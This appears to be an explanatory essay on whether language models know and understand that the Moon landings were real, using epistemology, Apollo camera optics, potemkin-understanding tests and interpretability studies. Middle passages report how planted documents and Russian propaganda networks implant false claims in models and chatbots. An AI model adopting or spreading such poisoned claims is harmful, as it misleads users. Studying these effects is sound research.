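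Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a clock at noon and sees that it shows twelve, unaware that it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but she doesn't know that it is noon, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a little earlier or later. Checking the clock again would not have helped, since a stopped clock always shows the same time.

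A language model can give the same wrong answer every time. Without web search, a model trained before April 2026 will probably say that no crew has flown to the Moon since 1972, which was true until Artemis II, and it will keep saying so however often it is asked.

### Justification and reliability

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. A model that believes the Moon landings were real has plenty of evidence available, since its training text covers the rocks, the reflectors and the photographs from orbit. But having good evidence is different from basing a belief on it. The Stanford entry describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighborhood is dangerous and comes to believe it only when a black cat crosses the street. A model would resemble Ingrid if it had stored the facts about Apollo but rejected the hoax claim only because it sounded like a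 conspiracy theory.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases similar to Russell's clock, which persuaded most philosophers that a justified true belief can still not be knowledge. Some then replaced justification with reliability, the requirement that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Fred Dretske favored this approach partly because it allows a frog or a dog to know things without being able to give reasons. With this approach, we also wouldn't have to decide whether a language model can have reasons.

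However, it is hard to say which process should count. Blanket rejection of conspiracy claims is reliable for famous hoaxes but not for true claims that sound like them. A well-known example about barns suggests that a model that rejects all such claims would lack knowledge even when it was right. Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. He believes it is a barn, and his eyesight is generally reliable, but most people would say he doesn't know it is a barn, because any of the fakes would have fooled him.

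A model that rejects every claim that sounds like a conspiracy theory will correctly reject the moon hoax, but it would also reject the true claim that NASA erased the telemetry tapes. Its correct answer therefore doesn't show that it knows the hoax claim is false.

### If NASA had faked the landings

Robert Nozick proposed a condition on knowledge that philosophers call sensitivity. A person knows $p$ by some method only if, were $p$ false, the person would not believe $p$ by that method. To apply the condition, we imagine a situation in which $p$ is false but which is otherwise as close as possible to the actual one, and ask whether the person would still believe $p$ by the same method.

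If NASA had faked the Moon landings and kept the secret, the newspapers, textbooks and rebuttals of the hoax claim would contain the same words as they do now. Training on them would produce the same model, which would still call the landings real. The model's belief that NASA did not fake them is therefore not sensitive to whether it did.

Like the model, almost everyone who learned about Apollo from books or television would still believe in the landings if they had been faked. The astronauts are an exception, because they would know they had not been to the Moon. Anyone who denies on these grounds that the model knows the landings were real must also deny that nearly all of us know it.

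The result also depends on how we word the belief. We could test "People landed on the Moon in 1969" instead of "NASA did not fake the landings". If no one had landed in 1969, the most likely reason would be that the mission had failed or been delayed. Newspapers would have reported this, and a model trained on them would not believe in a 1969 landing. So this belief is sensitive, and strangely, a model can know that people landed on the Moon without knowing that NASA didn't fake the landings.

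Philosophers call such results "abominable conjunctions". In the usual example, George knows that he has hands but, by Nozick's sensitivity condition, doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon. Most philosophers now reject the condition for this reason. Nozick accepted the consequence and denied that we always know what we can see follows from what we know.

Many philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which requires that the person could not easily have been wrong. In one common version, a belief in $p$ is safe if $p$ is true in all nearby situations in which the person believes $p$ by the same method. Nearby situations are those that could easily have come about. Timothy Williamson allows no errors in them, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones.

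A successful secret hoax could not easily have happened, because so many people would have had to keep quiet. The model's belief can therefore be safe even though it isn't sensitive. Someone who believes in the hoax will deny that it was unlikely, but that disagreement is about Apollo and affects what people know as much as what models know.

### Two models trained alike

Even if the landings could not easily have been fake, the model could have ended up with a different belief about them. A developer could train two models the same way, except that accurate accounts of Apollo dominate one model's training text and hoax stories dominate the other's. If each model adopts the more common account, one will answer that the landings were real and the other that NASA staged them. Is the accurate model right only by luck?

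The version of safety given above is too easy to satisfy. The landings took place in all nearby situations, so a belief that they took place can't be false in any of them, even if it came from a coin toss. Mathematical truths raise the same problem, because they could not have been false at all. For them, Pritchard also asks whether the same method could easily have led to a different, false belief. Williamson likewise requires that the person could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. The same method produced a false belief in the model trained on hoax stories.

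Whether the accurate model's belief is safe then depends on how easily the developer could have trained it on the other text. If the developer collected a broad sample of English writing, a different choice of websites would hardly have changed the balance of text about Apollo. If the text came from a handful of forums, choosing different forums might have reversed that balance. The model's answer, and everything inside the model, could be the same in both cases, but its belief would be safe only with the broad sample.

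Some philosophers would say that the accurate model lacks knowledge even then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes Jennifer Lackey's example of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn. Lackey argues that Quinn doesn't know this, because he would have believed Kevin even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. A model that adopts the most common account relies on its training text in much the same way.

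A better method would give the right answer even from worse text, for example by weighing sources instead of counting pages. Suppose that 900 pages support the hoax and 100 support the landings, but that the 900 all copy three original authors, while the 100 go back to ten sources that worked independently. If each original source is right 80% of the time, and we start with even odds, the odds that the landings were real are

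$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{10-3} = 4^7 = 16{,}384 \text{ to } 1.$$

Counting pages would instead favor the hoax nine to one. A model could also check whether the hoax story fits with text on other subjects, such as photography or the Soviet space program, which hoax writers had little reason to falsify. Both methods fail if the text contains no good sources and nothing that conflicts with the hoax, but a person who had read only that text would be fooled too.

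### How training settles a conflict

What a model learns from ordinary training seems to depend heavily on how often a claim appears, at least in small models. Krestnikov trained models on contradictory solutions to mathematics problems and varied how common the errors were. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90%. When correct and false solutions were equally common, models with up to about 3 billion parameters showed no preference for the correct ones.

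Scattered errors again had less influence. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that only copied frequencies would have assigned the correct solution a probability of 20%. The largest model in the main experiment assigned it 36.1%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

Krestnikov's training text did not identify where a solution came from, so the models could not compare sources. The implanted claims in *Believe It or Not* are closer to real text. All the documents for a claim came from one invented account, yet the models usually adopted the claim, so they evidently did not give the documents less weight for sharing an origin.

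A language model can learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones if its training text clearly labels the source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers marked each statement with one of two random strings, one for a reliable source and one for an unreliable source. The model first learned from examples how reliable each source was. When it was then trained on new statements, it absorbed more from those marked with the reliable source's string. Web pages have no such marks. A web address or writing style might serve the same purpose, though a hoax writer can imitate the style.

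There is more evidence about how models handle conflicting sources in a prompt, which is a different process from training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but simply repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model it tested consistently relied on the more reliable of two sources. Meta's Llama models favored whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favored the last. These models are no longer the best available, but false claims are easy to repeat, so it matters if repetition can sway a model.

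Propagandists are already trying to exploit it. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that the Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation based in Moscow, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The monitoring company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's falsehoods about a third of the time. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR later found that chatbots named the network as a source for only 2 of 30 queries. Both results can be true, because a chatbot can repeat a false story without citing the site that started it.

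A July 2026 study by the think tank Demos suggests that the problem persists. It analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. A model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the outlet as its source. Publishing a correction may not fix this. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

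Some of these errors come from web search rather than training. Demos warns that propagandists place false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots find it when they search. Company policy could matter too. Centrum.cz reports that Alice, a model from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. The figure doesn't show whether this comes from Alice's training text, as with the model trained on hoax stories, or from Yandex's choices.

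The moon hoax would be a difficult target for such a campaign because half a century of accurate text about the landings already exists. But a few hundred planted articles might be most of the text about a story that appeared last week. The same model, using the same method, could therefore know that the moon-hoax claim is false but reject a newer false claim only by luck.

### A good source that doesn't know

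People who ask a chatbot about the moon hoax may care less about whether it knows the answer than about whether they can learn the answer from it. Another of Lackey's examples is Stella, a creationist who teaches fourth grade. She has read textbooks on evolution and doesn't believe them, but she teaches her class what they say, including that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the children come to know this from Stella, although she doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

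One reply is that the knowledge comes from the biologists who wrote Stella's books, and that she merely passes it on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* adds that Lackey and others have answered with cases in which even the first person in the chain lacks the knowledge. This dispute makes little difference to a chatbot's users, because what the chatbot says about Apollo goes back to engineers, astronauts and geologists who knew the facts. Users can therefore learn from it even if it has no beliefs.

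Stella is a good source because she keeps to the textbook. If she taught creationism whenever a pupil asked for it, the class would have less reason to trust her lessons. A chatbot that calls the Moon landing fake after a long enough conversation is a worse source in that conversation, even if a probe shows that it still has the facts. A model can also fail to give an answer it has stored, like the models that never produced the stored answer to a question in a thousand attempts.

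Philosophers also disagree about when a listener is justified in believing a speaker. Some hold that we may believe what others tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. Others hold that we need positive grounds for thinking the source is reliable. A user who trusts a chatbot because it always gives the same answer has no such grounds, and neither does someone who keeps checking the stopped clock. The user could get some by testing the chatbot on similar questions whose answers they can check independently.

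### Five definitions and how to test them

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. The table applies them to the belief that the moon-hoax claim is false.

| What knowledge requires | Proposed test | Result for the moon hoax |
|---|---|---|
| A true belief that fits everything else the model believes (Sartwell) | Check what follows from the claim and look for contradictions | Fails if the model also says that no crew could survive the radiation belts |
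| A justified true belief | Find training text that states the claim, or check the model's reasoning | Passes if the reasoning is sound |
| A basic state that we can't break down into belief and other parts (Williamson) | Look for the claim in the model's store of knowledge | Unclear, since nobody has identified such a store |
| A true belief that comes from aiming at the truth (Zagzebski) | Show that the model relied on data it can recognize as reliable | Fails if the model rejects every conspiracy claim; otherwise unknown |
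| A belief that leads to correct predictions on relevant matters (Austin) | Ask related questions and allow some mistakes | Passes if the model is usually right about Apollo |

Fierro and colleagues credit the justification-based definition to Nozick, but he actually proposed the sensitivity condition. The five definitions include neither sensitivity nor safety.

They tried some of the tests on a small model, Llama 3 8B, with the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model's output included the claims that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed Sartwell's definition. It passed the justification test because it could correctly explain why platypuses count as mammals, and it passed Austin's because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

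Sartwell's definition seems too strict here. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say, if asked quickly, that mammals don't lay eggs. Most people who know that the landings were real probably also have some mistaken belief about space that conflicts with them. The justification test is too lenient, because an explanation a model gives on request may have had nothing to do with its answer, so the model could pass the test and still be like Ingrid.

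Zagzebski's definition comes closest to addressing whether the accurate model was right by luck, but it is also the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing the belief to particular training documents and using a probe to test whether the model distinguishes reliable documents from unreliable ones. For the moon hoax, the probe would have to separate NASA's mission reports from hoax pamphlets by their reliability and not just by their style. Researchers would also need to show that the model's answer depended on that difference in reliability.

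The researchers also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Most people in both groups agreed with Zagzebski's definition (62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists). When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups said that models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). The survey is from 2024, so the answers about current models may have changed.

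## Whether the model understands why the claim is false

A pupil can know from a reliable teacher that NASA did not fake the Moon landings, and still be unable to answer a friend who asks why the photographs show no stars. The pupil understands the sentence "NASA faked the Moon landings" and knows it is false, but doesn't understand why.

To understand the claim that the Moon landings were faked, someone only has to grasp what would make it true, and people who believe in the hoax do. To know that the claim is false, they need a true belief with a suitable connection to the facts. Understanding why it is false also requires grasping the reasons. In one sense, the claim is false simply because astronauts landed on the Moon, but people who ask why usually want to know why the supposed signs of a hoax are what real landings would have produced. The missing stars are a good example because they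 have a definite physical cause.

### The abilities that make up understanding

In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so requires certain abilities as well as believing the right reason for it. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the fact from the reason and the reason from the fact, and do the same in similar cases where both are slightly different.

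The photographs show no stars because the cameras let in too little starlight. A person who has memorised this explanation can repeat it without understanding it. To test whether they understand it, we can change the camera settings and ask them what the photograph would show.

People often have some of these abilities without the others. A museum visitor may follow a guide's explanation of the missing stars but be unable to repeat it the next day. A keen photographer could also use it to work out the settings for a picture of Jupiter. If understanding consists of such abilities, it comes in degrees, and measuring how much of it a model has is more useful than asking whether it has any.

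Philosophers disagree about what kind of abilities these are. Some think they make understanding a kind of know-how, like being able to ride a bicycle. *Understanding not know-how* argues that they are the same cognitive abilities used in ordinary knowledge of facts. The wider question is whether understanding why is just more knowledge, which Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, calls one of the most debated questions in the field. A tester can leave that question open, because both sides expect someone who understands to explain things and draw conclusions. Hills also requires belief, so anyone who denies that models have beliefs will deny that they understand in Hills's sense, however well they do on the tests.

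### The missing stars, with numbers

The usual explanation is that cameras set for the sunlit ground don't pick up faint stars. NeuroLogica Blog adds that the cameras of the time could not record the ground and the stars in one picture. A model could repeat this from memory. Working through the numbers shows what else must be true if the explanation is right.

According to Moon Hoax Debunked's *Apollo still photography* (2017), the standard exposure for a subject in full sun was 1/250 of a second at f/11, usually through a 60 mm lens. On April 6, 2026, while the Moon hid the Sun, the Artemis II crew took a photograph that did record stars. PetaPixel's *Artemis II Astronauts Photograph Solar Eclipse From Beyond the Moon* (2026) gives its exposure settings.

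| | Apollo, sunlit ground | Artemis II, eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Focal length | 60 mm | 35 mm |
| f-number | 11 | 2 |
| Width of the opening | 5.5 mm | 17.5 mm |
| Exposure time | 1/250 s | 2 s |
| Sensitivity (ISO) | 64 to 160 | 1600 |

The width of the opening is the focal length $F$ divided by the f-number $N$. A star is so far away that its light lands on a single point of the film, so the light collected from it depends on the area of the opening and the exposure time $t$:

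$$\frac{L_{\text{Artemis}}}{L_{\text{Apollo}}} = \frac{(35/2)^2 \times 2}{(60/11)^2 \times 1/250} \approx 10.3 \times 500 \approx 5{,}100.$$

The Artemis camera collected about 5,100 times as much light from each star as the Apollo camera did. Its sensor was also set to be 10 to 25 times as sensitive as the Apollo film, for a total advantage of 50,000 to 130,000 times.

The ground, unlike a star, covers an area of the film, and a longer lens spreads its light over a larger area, so the focal length cancels out and the brightness on the film depends on $t/N^2$. An Apollo astronaut who had used the Artemis settings would have overexposed the sunlit ground by a factor of about 15,000. NASA's school worksheet *Where Did All the Stars Go?* illustrates the same trade-off with a retouched photograph in which a 20-second exposure has washed out the lunar surface. The Artemis crew avoided the problem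 because the side of the Moon facing them was dark. NASA's *Artemis II in Eclipse* (2026) explains that stars are usually too faint to appear in pictures of the Moon but are easy to photograph when the Moon is in darkness.

The figure of 5,100 comes from comparing two photographs and is not the threshold for stars to appear. Another Artemis picture full of stars was exposed for only a sixth of a second and collected about 440 times as much starlight as the Apollo setting, but its sensitivity was ISO 40000.

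### Questions that a slogan gets wrong

Suppose one model has learned only the slogan "The stars were too faint to photograph from the Moon", while another has learned how exposure works. Both would give the same answer about the famous photographs. The table shows how we should expect each model to answer some less familiar questions.

| Question | From the slogan | From the reasons |
|---|---|---|
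| Could a camera on a tripod in the lander's shadow, pointed at the sky for several seconds, record stars? | No | Yes, if it kept the sunlit ground out of view |
| Would stars appear behind a shaded rock at the setting for shadow, 1/250 s and f/5.6? | No | No, since this lets in only about four times as much light |
| Did any Apollo instrument photograph stars from the surface? | No | It was possible, given a long exposure and some shade |
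| Could a planet appear in a photograph at the daylight setting? | No | Yes, if it was bright enough |
| Should a Chinese lander's daytime pictures show stars? | No | No, for the same reason as Apollo's |
| Would the long exposure in the first question also work at noon on Earth? | No clear answer | No, because the air scatters sunlight and brightens the sky |

The slogan gives the right answer to two of these questions, so a tester who asked only those two would learn little. The question about the shaded rock could also identify a model that had learned the slightly better slogan "You can see stars if you photograph in the shade". Shade keeps glare out of the lens, but the shutter still has to stay open long enough to record the stars.

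The astronauts did photograph stars from the surface. During Apollo 16 in April 1972, John Young set up an ultraviolet telescope with a built-in camera on a tripod in the lander's shadow, and the crew brought back 178 frames, according to NASA's *Remembering the First Moon-Based Telescope*. Space Center Houston's *Remembering Dr. George Carruthers* reports that the instrument recorded more than 550 stars, nebulae and galaxies. Its exposures lasted up to 30 minutes. Unlike the astronauts' ordinary cameras, it could not detect visible light, but it worked under the conditions that the explanation predicts.

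A model can't deduce from optics that anyone took a telescope to the Moon to photograph stars. If it answers that long exposures from a shaded camera would have shown stars but that it doesn't know whether anyone tried, it lacks a piece of history but still understands why stars are missing from the Apollo photos. A model that names the Apollo 16 camera but denies that a long exposure could show stars knows the history but doesn't understand why the stars are missing.

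Moon Hoax Debunked's *Why are there no stars in the photographs?* (2017) identifies Venus as a faint dot in three Apollo 16 frames taken at daylight settings, where astronomers calculate it should have been. According to the same page, Soviet and Chinese landers' photographs of the lunar sky also show no stars. On the lunar surface, glare hid the stars from astronauts when they were outside, but Jones (2011), in *Navigation Stars used in the AOT*, describes how crews used a telescope in the lander to sight stars and work out which way the lander was facing.

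All of these answers are on the web, so a model could have memorised them, but a tester can make up a new case. Suppose an astronaut loads the Apollo film into a camera with a 50 mm lens and photographs the horizon at f/4 for 1/60 of a second. This would collect about 22 times as much starlight as the standard Apollo setting. Venus, which the standard setting recorded faintly, is roughly ten times as bright as Sirius, the brightest star. Sirius should therefore be barely visible if it is in the picture, with hardly any other stars, and the sunlit ground would be overexposed by a factor of about thirty. To reach this answer, a model would have to combine the reasons in a way that no rebuttal of the hoax does.

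### Two arguments that a text predictor can't understand

Some philosophers and linguists would deny that even this answer showed understanding. John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument for their view. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to find which symbols to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. Searle later set out the argument in steps:

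1. A computer program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Rules for handling symbols are not enough by themselves to produce contents.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind.

The story of the room supports the third step. The most popular reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that he would then be running a second mind whose thoughts he doesn't share, so we can't infer from his own ignorance that the second mind doesn't understand Chinese. Our intuitions about such a case may not be reliable, because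 the second mind and a man who can memorise enough rules to discuss anything in Chinese both seem strange.

Another reply is to put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle objected that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols. Critics respond that nerve signals reach the brain in much the same way. Searle held that brains produce understanding through causal powers that a program lacks, but he did not identify those powers in a way that would let us check a machine for them.

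If someone asked the man in Chinese about the 50 mm lens, he would send back the right answer about Sirius. He would pass every test based on the abilities Hills describes, so no test of a model's answers can count against Searle's conclusion. People who think understanding consists of such abilities must either reject the third step or say that the room understands.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an argument that makes a prediction. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict their replies, and eventually cuts in and poses as one of them. Small talk goes well. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has only ever encountered the messages, and it can't help. The reasoning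 behind the story has three premises:

1. The meaning of a sentence connects its words with what a speaker intends to communicate, usually about something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives the words without the things they are about.
3. Nobody can learn that connection from the words alone.

If a model trained only on text does not learn what sentences mean, it would not understand even the sentence "NASA faked the Moon landings", let alone why the claim is false.

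Critics of the third premise point out that people's words depend on the world, so a system that predicts those words well may have to reconstruct some of that world. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a small language model that did this. Researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They removed one opening, which accounted for a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, and the model still produced legal moves after that opening. Using probes, researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they changed a disc in that internal record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the changed board.

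A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that the model had learned the structure of the game without connecting it to any real discs. The dispute is then about the first premise. Beckmann and Queloz draw on a philosophical tradition in which understanding a concept largely means mastering its connections to other concepts, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried" and "man". A person blind from birth can learn from descriptions why the Apollo photographs show no stars, and it would be odd to deny that this person understands the reason.

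A current chatbot would probably give sensible advice about the bear, but this is a weaker answer to the octopus argument than it seems, because the chatbot was trained on many pages about bears and sticks and the octopus had read only two people's messages. Leading models also train on images and the results of running code, so the second premise is no longer true of them. The argument is strongest against a model trained on a small amount of text about few subjects.

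### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can apply the concepts they can explain. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

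Their theory starts from the way exams work for people. A few good questions are enough because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into right and wrong, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f = f^* \text{ on } S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^* \text{ everywhere}.$$

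A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept, but a model may have interpretations outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, so it could answer the same questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The paper then measured how often they failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example that met certain constraints, and equally often when they had to edit one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The paper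 reports this rate as 55% because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing would score 100%.

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better overall. It failed 39% of the time when producing examples and 52% of the time when editing them. In a separate test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, a reasoning model from the same company, did so in 1.5%.

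One objection to the design is that people also misapply concepts they can define. Many psychology students could define the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot it in a Reddit post, the source of the study's texts on bias. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but people's scores on the same questions would be better evidence.

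Another objection is that a definition is a poor keystone because it is easy to memorise. The researchers checked this by also requiring correct answers to some of the classification questions, but the models did only modestly better on the rest. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would do that only 60% of the time.

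Some failures may have little to do with the concept being tested. Language models process tokens rather than sounds, so a model might understand exactly what a rhyme is but lack reliable information about how two words are pronounced. The formal definition counts a model as misunderstanding a concept if it gets a single example wrong, so it doesn't allow for such gaps, for slips or for partial understanding. If understanding comes in degrees, a model that classifies 72% of examples correctly has some understanding, though much less than its definitions would suggest.

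The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current ones. The method would still work for the missing-stars argument. A tester could ask a model to explain exposure, then to identify camera settings that would record stars, suggest a new combination that would also work, and correct one that wouldn't. A model that explained exposure correctly but failed the other tasks would have a potemkin understanding of why the hoax argument is wrong.

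### Principles inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz look for understanding in a model's internal workings instead of its answers. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco". At the second, it connects things with facts about them and tracks changes, as the Othello model did with its board. At the highest, which they call principled understanding, it replaces memorised cases with a rule that produces them all.

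Their main example of principled understanding is a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained to do addition in which the numbers wrap around after 112, as hours do after 12 on a clock. So 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%.

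Nanda and colleagues worked out what it had learned. It treated each number as a rotation around a circle, added the rotations for $a$ and $b$, and gave each possible answer $c$ a score based on

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

For 55 + 71 and $c = 13$, the angle is a whole number of turns, so the cosine has its maximum value, 1. With $k = 1$, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two answers reliably. The model therefore added up the scores for five different values of $k$. A higher $k$ separates neighbouring answers much better, but gives high scores to some more distant ones. With $k = 30$, for example, the answer 12 would score −0.10. Only the correct answer scores highly for every value of $k$.

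This model could apply its principle to new cases, but it only processed sums, so it could not explain the principle or follow anyone else's explanation. GPT-4o could explain rhyme but failed to apply the explanation. Each model had only some of the abilities Hills describes, so evidence that a model has one of them is weak evidence that it has the rest.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit for addition meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. Someone could object that a pocket calculator also gets every sum right from a compact set of rules, and nobody credits it with understanding. But an engineer put the rules into the calculator, while the model acquired its rules by training on examples. This difference matters only if understanding depends partly on how a system came to work the way it does, and not just on how it works now.

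Researchers have traced circuits most clearly in small models with a single task, but they have also done so in commercial ones. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the size of the answer, another computed that it ended in 5, and a third that it ended in 95. Beckmann and Queloz describe such models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from verbatim memory to general principles. The better mechanism doesn't always determine the output. Researchers found a circuit that correctly distinguished logically valid arguments from invalid ones, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements sounded could override it.

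### What a particular answer draws on

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, and computers have checked some of the proofs. A model can't recite a proof that nobody has written, so these results are strong evidence that the best models can reason well beyond their training text. The optics that explains the missing stars is easy compared with such proofs.

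A model that has this ability may not use it when a user asks about the moon hoax. A mathematician who could prove that seven times eight is 56 still answers from memory. A model has even less need to work out why the Apollo photographs show no stars, because its training text contains the answer many times. Beckmann and Queloz similarly conclude from the mix of mechanisms that even broad success doesn't show whether a model relied on a unifying principle or on many shallow rules. Near the end of a game, the Othello model seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were enough when few moves remained.

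Memory and reasoning are partly separate inside a model, so researchers can study them one at a time. Beckmann and Queloz report an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model's parameters that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in front of it. A researcher could do the same to a chatbot, give it the Apollo camera settings, and ask why the photographs show no stars. If it could still explain this, it would not need a stored rebuttal to do so, though the unaltered chatbot might use one anyway.

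A better way to study a particular answer is to change the facts it should depend on and see whether the answer changes too. One version of the prompt could give an exposure of 1/250 of a second and another 10 seconds, both with the camera pointed at the black sky from the lander's shadow. Other versions could change only the astronaut's name. If the model predicts stars only for the long exposure, whatever the astronaut's name, its answer depends on the exposure. If it always says that the ground was sunlit, it is repeating a memorized explanation, even though that explanation is true of the famous photographs.

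Researchers with access to the activations could look for where the model represents the exposure time. They could then alter that representation without changing the prompt, as others did with a model's representation of the discs on an Othello board. If the model switched from predicting a black sky to predicting stars, its original answer would have depended on the exposure time, the reason it gave.
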